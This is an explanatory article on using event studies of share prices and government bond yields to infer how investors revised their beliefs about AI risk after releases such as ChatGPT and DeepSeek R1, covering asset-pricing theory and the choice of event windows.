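# Event studies of AI releases: measuring how investors update their beliefs about AI risk

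## What an event study of an AI release measures

An event study infers the effect of news from how prices move around the date the news arrives. Economists first applied the method to company announcements such as stock splits, mergers and earnings reports, and later to new laws and regulations. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence. They measure how the prices of shares or government bonds change around the release of a notable AI product, and infer what investors learned from it. Much of this work concerns tail outcomes, which are improbable and extreme, whether good or bad. Examples include a ruinous lawsuit at one firm, a collapse in the demand for human labour, explosive economic growth and human extinction.

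Such outcomes are hard to study in other ways. Researchers can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past frequency because there are no past cases to count. A new technology's effects on output take years to show up in economic statistics, while prices are available the same day.

### Why prices depend on beliefs about the future

A share entitles its owner to part of a firm's future profits, and a bond to fixed payments on fixed dates. What a buyer will pay today depends on how much she expects to receive and on how much she will value the money when it comes. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, start from the standard way of writing this:

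price today = expected value of (M × Y)

Here Y is the payoff at some later date and M is the stochastic discount factor, the weight the market puts today on one unit of payoff in each possible future state. The weight is usually higher for bad states than for good ones, because an extra dollar is worth more to people in a slump than in a boom. The change in price from just before a piece of news to just after it closely approximates the change in the expected value of M × Y. Such a change means investors have revised their view of the payoff, its value to them, or both.

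*Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote for that year's Nobel Prize in economics, gives the usual argument for why a share's price should move when news arrives and not months later. If investors could foresee that a share would rise a great deal over the next year, they would buy it at once and push the price up until nothing remained to gain. The remaining price movements follow news, which nobody can foresee. There is good evidence for this over short periods. Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll found in 1969 that share prices responded very quickly to news of stock splits, and a later study of dividend increases found a jump around the announcement and then no clear trend over the next twelve trading days.

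### Abnormal returns

The earliest event studies counted raw price changes. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. Such a count can mislead because most shares rise when the whole market rises, whether or not they have split. Later researchers therefore measured the abnormal return, which is a share's return minus the return it would probably have earned without the event, estimated from the market's movement or another benchmark.

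The most common benchmark is the market model, a straight line fitted to the share's past returns:

expected return = α + β × market return

The researcher estimates α and β from a period before the event, often several months of daily data, so that the event does not affect the estimates. The slope β, called the market beta, describes how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If a share has a beta of 1.2 and an α of zero, and the market rises 2% on the day of an AI release, the share's expected return is 2.4%. If the share falls 1% that day, its abnormal return is −1% − 2.4% = −3.4%.

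Investors may need more than a day to work out what a release means, and some may hear of it early. Researchers therefore choose an event window, the trading days over which they measure the reaction, and add up the abnormal returns inside it to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. If the same share rises 0.5% on the next day while the market rises 1%, that day's abnormal return is −0.7%, and the two-day CAR is −4.1%. CAR[-1,+10] covers the twelve trading days from one day before the event to ten days after it.

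Because it subtracts the return predicted by the market model, this kind of event study detects differences between firms but misses a fear that lowers all their share prices in proportion to their betas. This limitation matters a good deal for AI. Suppose that a release led investors to mark down every firm by 3%. The index would fall 3%, the market model would predict a 3% fall for any share with a beta of one and an α of zero, and that share's abnormal return would be zero.

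### Bond yields

Researchers use government bonds to measure investors' fears and hopes about the economy as a whole. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond until it falls due. A bond that pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then yields 4% if it costs $67.56 today, and 3.9% if it costs $68.21. Price and yield move in opposite directions, but MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article on an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's work, describes falling yields and mistakenly reports that bond prices also fell. Bond traders count changes in yield in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. A fall from 4% to 3.9% is ten basis points, and it raises the price of the ten-year bond in the example by almost 1%.

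The attraction of bonds is that the payment is fixed. When a share price changes, either Y or M may have changed. When the price of a safe bond changes, Y is the same as before, so investors must have changed the value they put on money at that future date. (US government bonds are not perfectly safe, and inflation can erode a fixed payment, so the separation is less clean in practice than on paper.)

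### What the inference assumes

Economists often describe the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* (2021) explains that natural experiments rely on naturally occurring differences between groups that do and do not experience some condition. An AI release fits this description only in part. It resembles an experiment because the developer picks the date for its own reasons and ordinary investors have no say in it. But every firm in the market gets the same release on the same day, so there is no untreated group. Researchers can instead compare firms with high and low AI exposure, using a measure fixed before the event, or compare release dates with placebo dates, when no release took place.

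The conclusion of an event study depends on assumptions. *Event Studies in Management Research* (McWilliams and Siegel, 1997) lists three: the event was unanticipated, nothing else of financial importance happened during the window, and markets are efficient, which in practice means investors act on the news within the window.

*The event was news.* Prices respond only to the part of an event that investors had not already expected. Suppose the arrival of an AI model lowers a firm's value by 4%, and investors had put the chance of its arrival at 75%. Three percentage points of the fall will have happened before release day, so the event study will find only the remaining one. For this reason, Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, insist that the event date is the day the market first learns of the event. That day may be earlier than the official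 release date if outside testers have had the model for a week. An information shock is an event that gives many investors new information, or draws their attention to existing information, at about the same time. Specialists had known about language models for years before ChatGPT. The price change would look the same whether investors in December 2022 were learning about these models or starting to pay attention to what they already knew.

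An event study assumes that no other relevant news arrived with the release. McWilliams and Siegel regard this as perhaps the most critical assumption, and they list ordinary business events that can violate it, such as a dividend, a rumoured merger, a large contract, a lawsuit or surprising earnings. In a traditional event study, hundreds of firms make their announcements on hundreds of different dates, so unrelated news tends to average out. In a study of a single AI release, all firms share the same date. If a central bank changes policy that week, the change affects the whole sample at once, and adding more firms does not help. Comparing firms removes the part of the effect that is common to all of them. But if the change hits indebted firms harder, and those firms also have high AI exposure, that difference remains. Andrews and Farboodi pool 30 release dates, which reduces the distortion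 from other news as long as that news does not systematically fall on the same days as the releases.

*Prices absorbed the news within the window.* A longer window gives investors more time but also lets in more unrelated news, so this requirement conflicts with the previous one. McWilliams and Siegel complain that many researchers handle the conflict carelessly. Of the 29 management studies they reviewed, one on mergers used windows reaching as far as 64 months after the event, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that markets react quickly. They accept a long window when information comes out slowly, but they expect the researcher to justify it. A new general-purpose technology could reasonably qualify for that exception, even though a longer window makes the estimate noisier, because investors had to work out what a chatbot meant for insurers and retailers as well as for software firms.

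Share prices can react quickly to news and still be wrong. Robert Shiller showed in 1981 that they swing far more than later dividends could justify. An event study can still measure what investors came to believe, but Shiller's finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the price change as a forecast of what AI will do.

### Three different things called "AI risk"

Studies in this field use "AI risk" for dangers that have little in common, and a method that can detect one may be useless for another.

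The narrowest meaning of AI risk is harm at individual firms that use AI. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) covers data breaches, lawsuits over discrimination by automated systems, AI-generated misinformation and liability for products that act on their own. Firms differ in how much AI they use and how carefully they manage it, so a researcher can test whether investors fear these harms by comparing firms' abnormal returns. Ceccarelli and Wang sort firms by ESG score, a rating agency's measure of how a firm handles environmental, social and governance matters, and find that low-scoring firms did worse than high-scoring ones after ChatGPT's release. The benchmark removes market-wide movement, but this doesn't weaken the test, because the hypothesis is about differences between firms.

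Share prices are a poor gauge of economy-wide disruption to jobs and incomes, because a technology that replaces workers could raise profits while lowering wages, and a share index would then rise. Government bonds are more promising, because their prices depend on how well off investors expect to be in ten or thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields tended to fall around AI releases. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that investors might expect AI to displace workers, widen inequality and hold back consumption, but said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for that explanation.

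Comparing firms cannot measure investors' beliefs about human extinction, because extinction would take all of them and nobody would be left to collect on a bet against it. A higher perceived risk of extinction should instead lower the value of payments due afterwards. If investors came to see an additional 1% chance that humanity would not exist in ten years, and changed no other belief, a ten-year bond should lose about 1% of its price, and its yield should rise by about ten basis points. But good news can also raise yields, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher interest rate. The central argument of *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) is that, in standard theory, long-term interest rates after inflation should rise whether investors expect AI to bring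 explosive growth or extinction. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a rise in yields alone which of the two investors have in mind.

So evidence about one of these dangers does not apply to the others. Investors may or may not mark down the shares of firms with weak data security, but neither result would show whether they fear extinction.

### What a price change leaves open

Even where all three assumptions hold, the researcher gets only one number, which several different changes in investors' views could have produced. Suppose investors expect a firm to earn $10 million a year indefinitely and require a return of 8%, so the firm is worth 10 ÷ 0.08 = $125 million. After an AI release, its value falls by 4%, to $120 million. Perhaps investors now see a 1% chance each year of an AI failure costing $40 million, which lowers expected earnings to $9.6 million. Perhaps they see a 2% chance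 each year of a failure costing $20 million, which lowers expected earnings by the same amount. Or their estimate of average earnings may not have changed, but they are more worried about holding the shares and now require a return of 8.33%. The price reflects the probability of the loss, its size, and the compensation investors demand for bearing the risk, so the researcher cannot separate these from the price alone.

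Share prices also reflect the gains investors expect from AI. In Ceccarelli and Wang's model, the change in a firm's value is the gain from higher productivity, minus the expected loss from accidents, minus a further discount for bearing the risk of those accidents. If a share price does not move, investors may have learned nothing about the firm, or its new prospects and new dangers may have cancelled out.

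Prices also reflect the views of the people who trade, weighted by their money. Someone who owns no shares or bonds and expects to lose her job to a machine has no direct influence on either price. The investors who set bond prices may also differ from those who set share prices. Andrews and Farboodi discuss the possibility that AI enriches shareholders while the holders of safe bonds fall behind, in which case bond yields could drop even as the economy grew faster. Caleb Maresca has built a model with this feature, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution posted under the title *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). And investors count only the losses that reach them. If a firm's AI system harms its customers and the firm never pays for it in fines, damages or lost business, its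 shareholders have no financial reason to sell.

Finally, an event study measures changes in beliefs, not their level. Chow and colleagues used the level in an earlier version of their argument, first posted online in January 2023. They argued that because interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, either investors did not expect transformative AI within that time or they were badly wrong about it. An event study cannot settle that question. If investors had thought an AI catastrophe quite likely on 29 November 2022 and exactly as likely a month later, that fear would not have shown up as a change in prices after ChatGPT's release.

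## What a change in beliefs about rare disasters should do to prices

Before looking for a price change after an AI release, a researcher needs to know how far investors' beliefs should move and how much the new beliefs should change the price. Bayes' rule gives the change in beliefs. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that AI will cause a ruinous failure at a certain firm. She then sees a demonstration that would be twice as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. Her odds should double to 2 to 99, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%.

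If investors raise the probability of a failure from 1% to 2%, the failure is still improbable, but the expected loss doubles. If the failure would destroy 40% of the firm's value, the expected loss rises from 0.4% of that value to 0.8%, and the share price should fall by about 0.4%. Many shares move more than that on an ordinary day. For the price to fall by 4%, investors would have to raise the probability from 1% to about 11%, which would require evidence about twelve times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the price falls that far without such a change in belief, something besides the expected loss must have changed.

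Bayes' rule also implies that an investor can't expect in advance to become more worried. Say the alarming demonstration had a 60% chance of appearing if the danger was real and a 30% chance if it was not. If it fails to appear, she should lower her probability of the danger from 1% to about 0.6%. Weighted by their chances, this decrease and the increase she would make if the demonstration appeared average out to zero. If fear rose at release after release, investors either had a run of bad surprises or were not following the rule.

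### Learning and salience

Investors may instead have already known about a danger but started paying attention to it only after a vivid event, an effect economists call salience. An investor who knows that the chance of failure is 2%, but gives it half the weight it deserves, values the firm as if the chance were 1%. When the danger becomes vivid, she gives it full weight and the price falls by the same 0.4%. Ceccarelli and Wang allow that ChatGPT's release could have changed either investors' beliefs or their attention, and derive the same predictions from each.

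*Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) gives some reason to take the emotional account seriously. It uses two decades of surveys in which investors estimated the chance of a catastrophic stock market crash. Their estimates were far above the historical frequency of crashes, and the part that fundamentals could not explain was strongly associated with negative emotion in what they wrote. But these investors exaggerated a rare danger, while the salience account of ChatGPT requires investors to have neglected one. Investors could have neglected the danger before the release and exaggerated it afterward, in which case the new price would reflect too high an estimate of the danger.

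A price may later recover because attention faded, or equally because reassuring news arrived, to which a careful Bayesian would also respond. Surveying the same investors about the danger before and after a release would distinguish these explanations better than prices can.

### Harm at a single firm

Ceccarelli and Wang model the harm AI could do to a firm as a jump, meaning a sudden loss that either happens in a given year or doesn't. Data breaches and discrimination suits arrive in this way, and there is no equally sudden piece of good luck to balance them. Each firm in the model has a level of AI adoption, z, and a quality of risk management, s, both between 0 and 1. Its chance of a loss is

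p = p0 + ηz(1 − s)²

Here p0 is the chance the firm would face without AI, and η (eta) measures how much danger AI adds when a firm manages it badly. The square expresses an assumption that improving from very poor to moderate management prevents more accidents than improving from good to excellent.

Suppose p0 is 1% and an AI release leads investors to raise η from 4% to 8%. For a firm that uses AI as heavily as possible (z = 1) and manages it badly (s = 0.2), the chance of a loss rises from 3.56% to 6.12%. For a firm that uses AI just as heavily but manages it well (s = 0.8), the chance rises only from 1.16% to 1.32%. For a firm that manages AI badly but uses a quarter as much of it, the chance rises from 1.64% to 2.28%.

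In the model, bad management also makes each accident more expensive. If the average loss is $40 million at the badly managed heavy user and $25 million at the well-managed one, the change in η adds about $1 million a year to the first firm's expected losses and $40,000 to the second's.

Investors may also want a higher return for holding a share exposed to such accidents. Ceccarelli and Wang make this tail-risk premium, λ (lambda), proportional to p times the square of the average loss, on the grounds that investors dislike both variability and a distribution with a long tail of bad outcomes. The firm's value is then

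V = (earnings without accidents − expected loss) ÷ (r + λ)

where r is the return investors require for the time value of money and ordinary market risk. Bad management lowers the top of the fraction and raises the bottom. Suppose both firms would earn $100 million a year without accidents, r is 8%, and the premium on the badly managed firm goes from 0.11% to 0.20%. Its value falls by about 2%, half of it from the expected loss and half from the premium. On the same scale, the well-managed firm loses less than 0.1%.

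The release also persuades investors that AI is more productive, which helps heavy users whatever the quality of their management. If that gain were worth 1.5%, the badly managed firm would end up 0.5% down and the well-managed one 1.4% up. So the model has little to say about whether a given share rises or falls, and its four predictions concern differences between firms:

1. Firms with better risk management do better after the release.
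2. The advantage of good management is larger among firms that use more AI.
3. If investors mainly revised the earnings they expect, analysts should revise their forecasts more favourably for well-managed firms.
4. If investors mainly revised the return they require, measures of downside risk should worsen more for badly managed firms. Researchers take these measures from option prices.

(Ceccarelli and Wang's formula for the change in value subtracts the whole expected loss and the whole premium, where it should subtract only the increases. That would be exact only if investors had ignored the danger before the release, but the predictions point the same way in either case.)

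Prediction 4 is less decisive than it looks, because a higher chance of a large loss makes a firm's prospects more lopsided even if investors want no extra return for bearing that risk.

Standard finance theory gives a reason to doubt that investors would want a premium for bearing this risk. If 500 firms each have a 5% chance of losing 30% of their value this year, and the accidents are unrelated, an investor who owns shares in one firm expects to lose 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Owning all 500 in equal amounts leaves the expected loss unchanged but cuts the standard deviation to 0.3 points. The diversified investor bears almost no risk from the accidents, so the price she will pay for any one share should fall by little more than the expected loss. Ceccarelli and Wang leave this effect out of their derivation. A firm's contribution to a portfolio's risk depends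 on its weight in the portfolio, which is close to zero in an economy with infinitely many small firms, like theirs.

If the objection is right, the claim that investors demand a premium is wrong, and the price of the badly managed firm in the example should fall by 1% instead of 2%. Predictions 1 and 2 still hold, because diversification can't remove an expected loss.

The premium could return if losses hit many firms at once. Many firms may rely on the same AI model and share its flaw, or regulators may start fining all of them in the same year. Ceccarelli and Wang mention enforcement as something that could raise η. If the 500 accidents all happened together, owning every share would be as risky as owning one. But the risk would then no longer be specific to a firm, and the premium should depend on how each firm's losses coincide with those of the rest of the market, which the formula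 for λ ignores. The premium could also survive if the people who set a share's price own little else or judge each share in isolation.

### Growth, danger and interest rates

No investor can diversify away a disaster that hits the whole economy. Her fear of one should therefore show up in M, the stochastic discount factor, and so in the price of safe bonds. To see how, consider a saver deciding whether to buy a bond that pays one unit of consumption next year. She keeps buying until the satisfaction she gives up today equals the satisfaction she expects to gain, which happens when

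bond price = β × expected value of [u′(C1) ÷ u′(C0)]

C0 and C1 are her consumption this year and next, and u′(C) is the extra satisfaction she would get from one more unit when she consumes C. β is slightly below 1 because she is impatient. The right-hand side is the expected value of M, counting any future in which she is dead as zero.

Economists usually assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption is u′(C) = C^−γ. If γ (gamma) is 2, doubling a saver's consumption cuts that value to a quarter. A saver who expects to be richer next year will therefore pay less for the bond, and its yield will rise. She will also pay less if she thinks she may not live to collect. If she becomes less sure how rich she will be, she will pay more, because an unexpected shortfall raises the value of an extra unit by more than an equal windfall lowers it.

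Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, derives a formula that combines these effects with a disaster people survive. With the letters changed to fit this section, it is

real yield ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ²v + q − d × [(1 − b)^−γ − 1]

A real yield is a yield after inflation. The rate of impatience is ρ (rho), expected growth is g, and v is the variance of growth. Each year there is a chance q that the world ends and a chance d of a slump that destroys a fraction b of consumption. The table starts from ρ = 1%, γ = 2, g = 2% with a standard deviation of 2%, and no disasters of either kind. It then changes one belief at a time.

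| What investors believe | Real yield |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.9% |
| Expected growth is 3% | 6.9% |
| The standard deviation of growth is 10% | 3.0% |
| Extinction has a 1% chance each year | 5.9% |
| A 30% slump has a 1% chance each year | 3.9% |

Chow and colleagues apply the growth term to transformative AI. If investors are certain about future growth, γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, then growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Uncertainty lowers yields, especially on long bonds. Suppose investors think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year forever. With the table's values for impatience and γ, the one-year yield is 12.7%, close to the 13% that a certain 6% growth rate would give, but the thirty-year yield is only 7.3%. If growth is fast, people will be so rich in thirty years that the bond's payment will hardly matter to them,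 so investors price the bond mostly for the slow-growth case.

Andrews and Farboodi use this pattern to distinguish between explanations for a change in yields. In the simplest version of their model, greater uncertainty about long-run growth lowers forward rates (the rates today's bond prices imply for future periods), and the drop is larger for more distant dates. A change in expected growth or in the risk of extinction shifts all the distant rates by the same amount.

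The link between growth and interest rates has some support in the data, but it is loose. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional growth forecasts in a data set covering 89 countries. Across their regressions of rate changes on forecast changes, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, less than the one or two points that the usual values of γ imply. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

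Their evidence on how extinction risk affects saving is mostly about individuals. In one experiment in Malawi, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. This is only indirect evidence of how extinction risk would affect the price of a Treasury bond.

In some respectable theories, the growth effect disappears. If people care only about how much they consume relative to their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone leaves an extra unit of consumption as valuable as before. The same can happen if AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want. In both cases extinction risk still raises yields, so a rise in yields would be a stronger sign that investors fear extinction than it is in the standard model. Yields can even fall if the growth goes to people other than those who price safe bonds, a possibility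 Andrews and Farboodi consider.

### Why extinction and abundance look alike

Andrews and Farboodi suppose that after some date, people's welfare may no longer depend on the assets they own, either because humanity is extinct or because AI has made everyone so rich that additional consumption is worthless to them. M is zero in both cases, so an extra 1% chance of either outcome within ten years lowers the price of a ten-year bond by the same 1%. Barro adds a third possibility, a general collapse of property rights in which every asset defaults, and shows that it affects prices in the same way as the end of the world.

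Jones (2023) explains in *The A.I. Dilemma* why abundance has this effect. When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit, and people approach it quickly as they get richer. With γ = 2, someone who consumes 55 times as much as today values an extra unit at about one three-thousandth of its present worth. Jones uses this to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for growth. In one version of his model, each year of using the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. The best policy with γ = 1 is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, it is to stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. A bond trader therefore has the same reason to sell whether the future brings abundance or extinction, even though the two are worth very different amounts to people.

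Jones also argues that the two possibilities are correlated, because an AI that could transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten human survival. A surprisingly capable model could therefore make investors raise both probabilities at once. That would make the standard prediction that yields should rise more reliable, but it would also make it harder to identify why they rose.

Share prices don't reliably break the tie. A share in a firm whose earnings grow with the economy is worth its current earnings divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate, if uncertainty is left aside. With impatience of 1%, γ = 2 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 5% and the share is worth 33 times earnings. If expected growth rises to 3%, the interest rate rises to 7% and the share falls to 25 times earnings. If growth stays at 2% but extinction has a 1% chance each year, the interest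 rate is 6% and the share again falls to 25 times earnings. (With γ below 1, faster growth would raise share prices. Chow and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, although the numerical example they give with it is correct.)

Andrews and Farboodi offer a partial check that compares two assets that pay on the same date, such as an ordinary Treasury bond and one linked to inflation. A higher chance that payments will be worthless by then cuts both prices by the same percentage, so their ratio doesn't change. If the ratio moves, investors must also have changed their minds about futures in which money still matters, for example about inflation. The check cannot distinguish extinction from abundance, because a higher chance of either leaves the ratio unchanged.

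### Disasters that people survive

A slump that destroys 30% of consumption has the opposite effect on bonds from extinction, because people survive it and value the bonds' payout more when they have less to consume. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about twice as much to them as it was before the slump. In the table, a 1% annual chance of such a slump lowers the yield by 1.04 percentage points, and a 1% annual chance of extinction raises it by one point. If an AI release made investors raise their estimates of both chances by the same amount, yields would barely move.

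In principle, the gap between the returns investors expect on shares and on safe bonds can distinguish fear of a survivable disaster from fear of extinction. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, finds that the gap widens with the risk of a survivable disaster, in which bonds hold their value and shares do not. Extinction risk leaves the gap unchanged, since extinction wipes out both. But nobody observes expected returns directly, and share prices are a poor substitute. Barro counted 60 slumps of at least 15% in 35 countries over a century, or a 1.7% chance per country per year. When he raises the risk from zero to that level in his model, with γ = 4, the real return on government bills falls from 12.7% to 3.5%. Share prices roughly double relative to earnings, because frightened people want to save more and buy shares as well as bills. In that model,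 it would therefore be a mistake to read a rising stock market as a sign of calm.

Barro's historical data also show that safe assets don't protect their owners in every disaster. During the Great Depression, shares in the countries he could measure lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation, while bills gained 7.5%. During the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18%, mostly because of inflation. Investors who expect an AI disaster to resemble the Depression have good reason to buy government bonds. They have much less reason to if they expect something closer to a war, in which the government inflates away its debts or defaults. In that case, a large increase in their fear could leave yields unchanged or raise them.

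## Choosing the event and the window

Once a researcher knows what price change to expect, she has to decide which news to study, when it reached investors, and how many trading days to allow for their reaction. Each choice can change the result, and she may be tempted to make them after seeing which version looks best.

### Who was surprised by ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" rather than a major product, and said the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training early that year. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described it as an early demo. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that beta testers had been lukewarm, partly because they didn't know what to talk to a chatbot about. The software developer Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many OpenAI employees did not notice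 the launch. Some who did bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

The chatbot's popularity surprised even the people who built it. In the same few days, non-specialist investors could have learned both what language models can do and how many people wanted to use one. An event study can't separate their reactions to the two.

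Attention kept growing for months. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December (ITIF, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*, 2023) and 100 million in January (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). Press coverage also grew. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December and 2,716 in February. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that coverage of companies' AI development jumped in the weeks of 12 and 19 February. By then Microsoft had invested billions more in OpenAI and relaunched its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, so the later coverage was partly about new events.

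Ceccarelli and Wang state that financial markets did not expect the release of ChatGPT, and they cite its 100 million users as evidence of how much attention it drew from investors. But their main window, CAR[-1,+10], closed on 14 December 2022, long before ChatGPT had that many users. How much investors had learned in the first two weeks therefore matters for their study. Their robustness checks give some indication of this by repeating the main estimate with windows of different lengths. The estimate is the difference in CAR associated with one extra point of ESG score, on a scale from 0 to 10.

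| Window | Last day | Difference in CAR (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CAR[-1,+1] | 1 December | 0.23 |
| CAR[-1,+3] | 5 December | 0.38 |
| CAR[-1,+5] | 7 December | 0.52 |
| CAR[-1,+10] | 14 December | 0.80 |
| CAR[-1,+15] | 21 December | 0.75 |

Ceccarelli and Wang would have found an effect too small to distinguish from chance if they had used a three-day window. The estimate more than triples over the next nine trading days and then levels off, as one would expect if investors needed about two weeks to take in the news. But unrelated news that hurt low-scoring firms in the same two weeks would produce a similar pattern, and their window ends on the day of a Federal Reserve interest rate decision.

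Other prices also moved slowly. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared firms by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could speed up. The gap in returns between the most and least exposed firms kept widening for several weeks after ChatGPT's release. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) studied 16 AI-themed cryptocurrencies that had no direct connection with ChatGPT. It estimated that ChatGPT raised their returns, compared with other cryptocurrencies, by 11% to 16% in the first month and by 35% to 41% over two months. Google searches for AI helped explain their prices only after the launch, while financial newswire coverage had little influence. That looks more like excitement spreading among small investors than a slow calculation of future earnings.

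### Release, press coverage or price fall

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, on 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, wiping out a record $589 billion of market value. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that commentators attributed the fall to R1's release.

The US stock market was closed on 20 January for a public holiday, so investors could first react on 21 January. A three-day window around that date, CAR[-1,+1], covers 17, 21 and 22 January and misses the fall. CAR[-1,+3] misses it by one trading day. A researcher who used either window could have concluded that Nvidia's shareholders did not care about R1. Using CAR[-1,+10] would have revealed one of the largest reactions to any AI release.

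*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) offers a reason for the delay. Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 at once, but public attention peaked on 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that prices moved after figures on the app's adoption and outside analyses of the model had circulated. Cheaper training threatens chipmakers' sales in a way that greater capability alone does not, and market commentary attributed part of the reaction to claims that DeepSeek had trained its models unusually efficiently.

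The Bluesky study uses 27 January as the event date, which is reasonable for social media posts. A study of share prices that did the same would be using the price fall to choose the date and then measuring the fall on that date. Suppose a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, and a researcher always picks the worst of the ten days after each release. She will find an average "reaction" of about −3% even if no release affects the share. Nvidia's fall was far too large to be explained this way, but smaller falls might be.

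The App Store ranking is a better guide to the event date than the peak in press coverage, because the ranking does not depend on share prices, while much of the coverage on 27 January was about Nvidia's share price. A researcher could, for example, date each release to the first day its app reached the top ten, as long as she included releases that left share prices unchanged.

Investors' reaction times can also change. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, investors reacted almost immediately, and Nvidia's stock fell 4.6% from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July. After R1, they had good reason to watch Chinese releases more closely. A window that suits one release may therefore be too short or needlessly long for another.

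Even the official release date can be ambiguous. Björkegren reports that Meta announced its Llama model on 24 February 2023 but gave the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them to the public on 3 March. A study of Meta's technical progress should use the February date, but a study of the dangers of freely available models should probably use the March date. Smaller discrepancies are common. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 3 to a livestream on 17 February 2025, two days before the date on the company's own announcement. A two-day discrepancy matters little in a window of several weeks but could make a three-day window miss the event.

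### Leakage and the width of the window

News about a model can also affect prices before its release. Andrews and Farboodi list several cases in which outsiders used a model before the public could. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and the US and British governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. If testers trade on what they learn, or tell others who trade on it, part of the price change will come before release day.

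Prediction markets show leakage more directly. Björkegren cites a market on the week in which OpenAI would release GPT-5. The price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. This shows that some traders had a good idea of the date, but not that they knew the model's quality. A model's quality probably matters more to share and bond prices than its release date. No practical window would capture all the information about GPT-5's quality, which Björkegren notes had been coming out gradually for months.

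Bond yields also tend to start moving before a release. They begin to move about seven trading days ahead in Björkegren's estimates, and ten to fifteen days ahead in Andrews and Farboodi's. Leaks could explain this, but the US government bond market is so large that a few testers' opinions would have to spread widely to move it. The same pattern would appear if AI companies tended to release models when yields were already falling for other reasons.

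A researcher can start the window earlier to allow for leakage and end it later to allow for slow learning. Andrews and Farboodi's preferred window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 after, and they also report results for 15 days on each side. A longer window includes more unrelated news. If daily changes are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of days.

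Suppose a release lowers the ten-year yield by ten basis points, with four coming in the three weeks before the release, three on the day itself and three in the three weeks after. Suppose also that daily changes in the yield from other causes have a standard deviation of six basis points.

| Window | Effect captured (basis points) | Standard deviation from other news (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
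| One day either side | about 3 | 10 |
| 15 days either side | 10 | 33 |
| 30 days either side | 10 | 47 |

Widening the window from 3 days to 31 triples both the measured effect and the noise. The researcher is no more likely to detect the effect, but she no longer understates its size by two-thirds. Widening the window to 61 days adds noise without capturing any more of the effect. The best window therefore depends on how early the news leaks and how slowly investors learn, which she doesn't know in advance. If she chooses the window by looking at when yields moved, she risks fitting it to chance movements in the data. Björkegren supports his choice of 15 days partly by noting that yields were flat before then in the longer window. This is a useful check if the window was chosen for other reasons.

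### One release or many

In the example, other news would hide the effect of any single release on bond yields, whichever window the researcher used. A study of one launch therefore has to compare firms. The launch of ChatGPT suits such a study because it was sudden and famous and came before investors were used to frequent new models. But it happened only once, so Ceccarelli and Wang cannot show whether the same difference between firms would have appeared if OpenAI had launched in October or February, even with more than 1,800 firms in their main sample. They partly address this by repeating the test on a second event, the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023.

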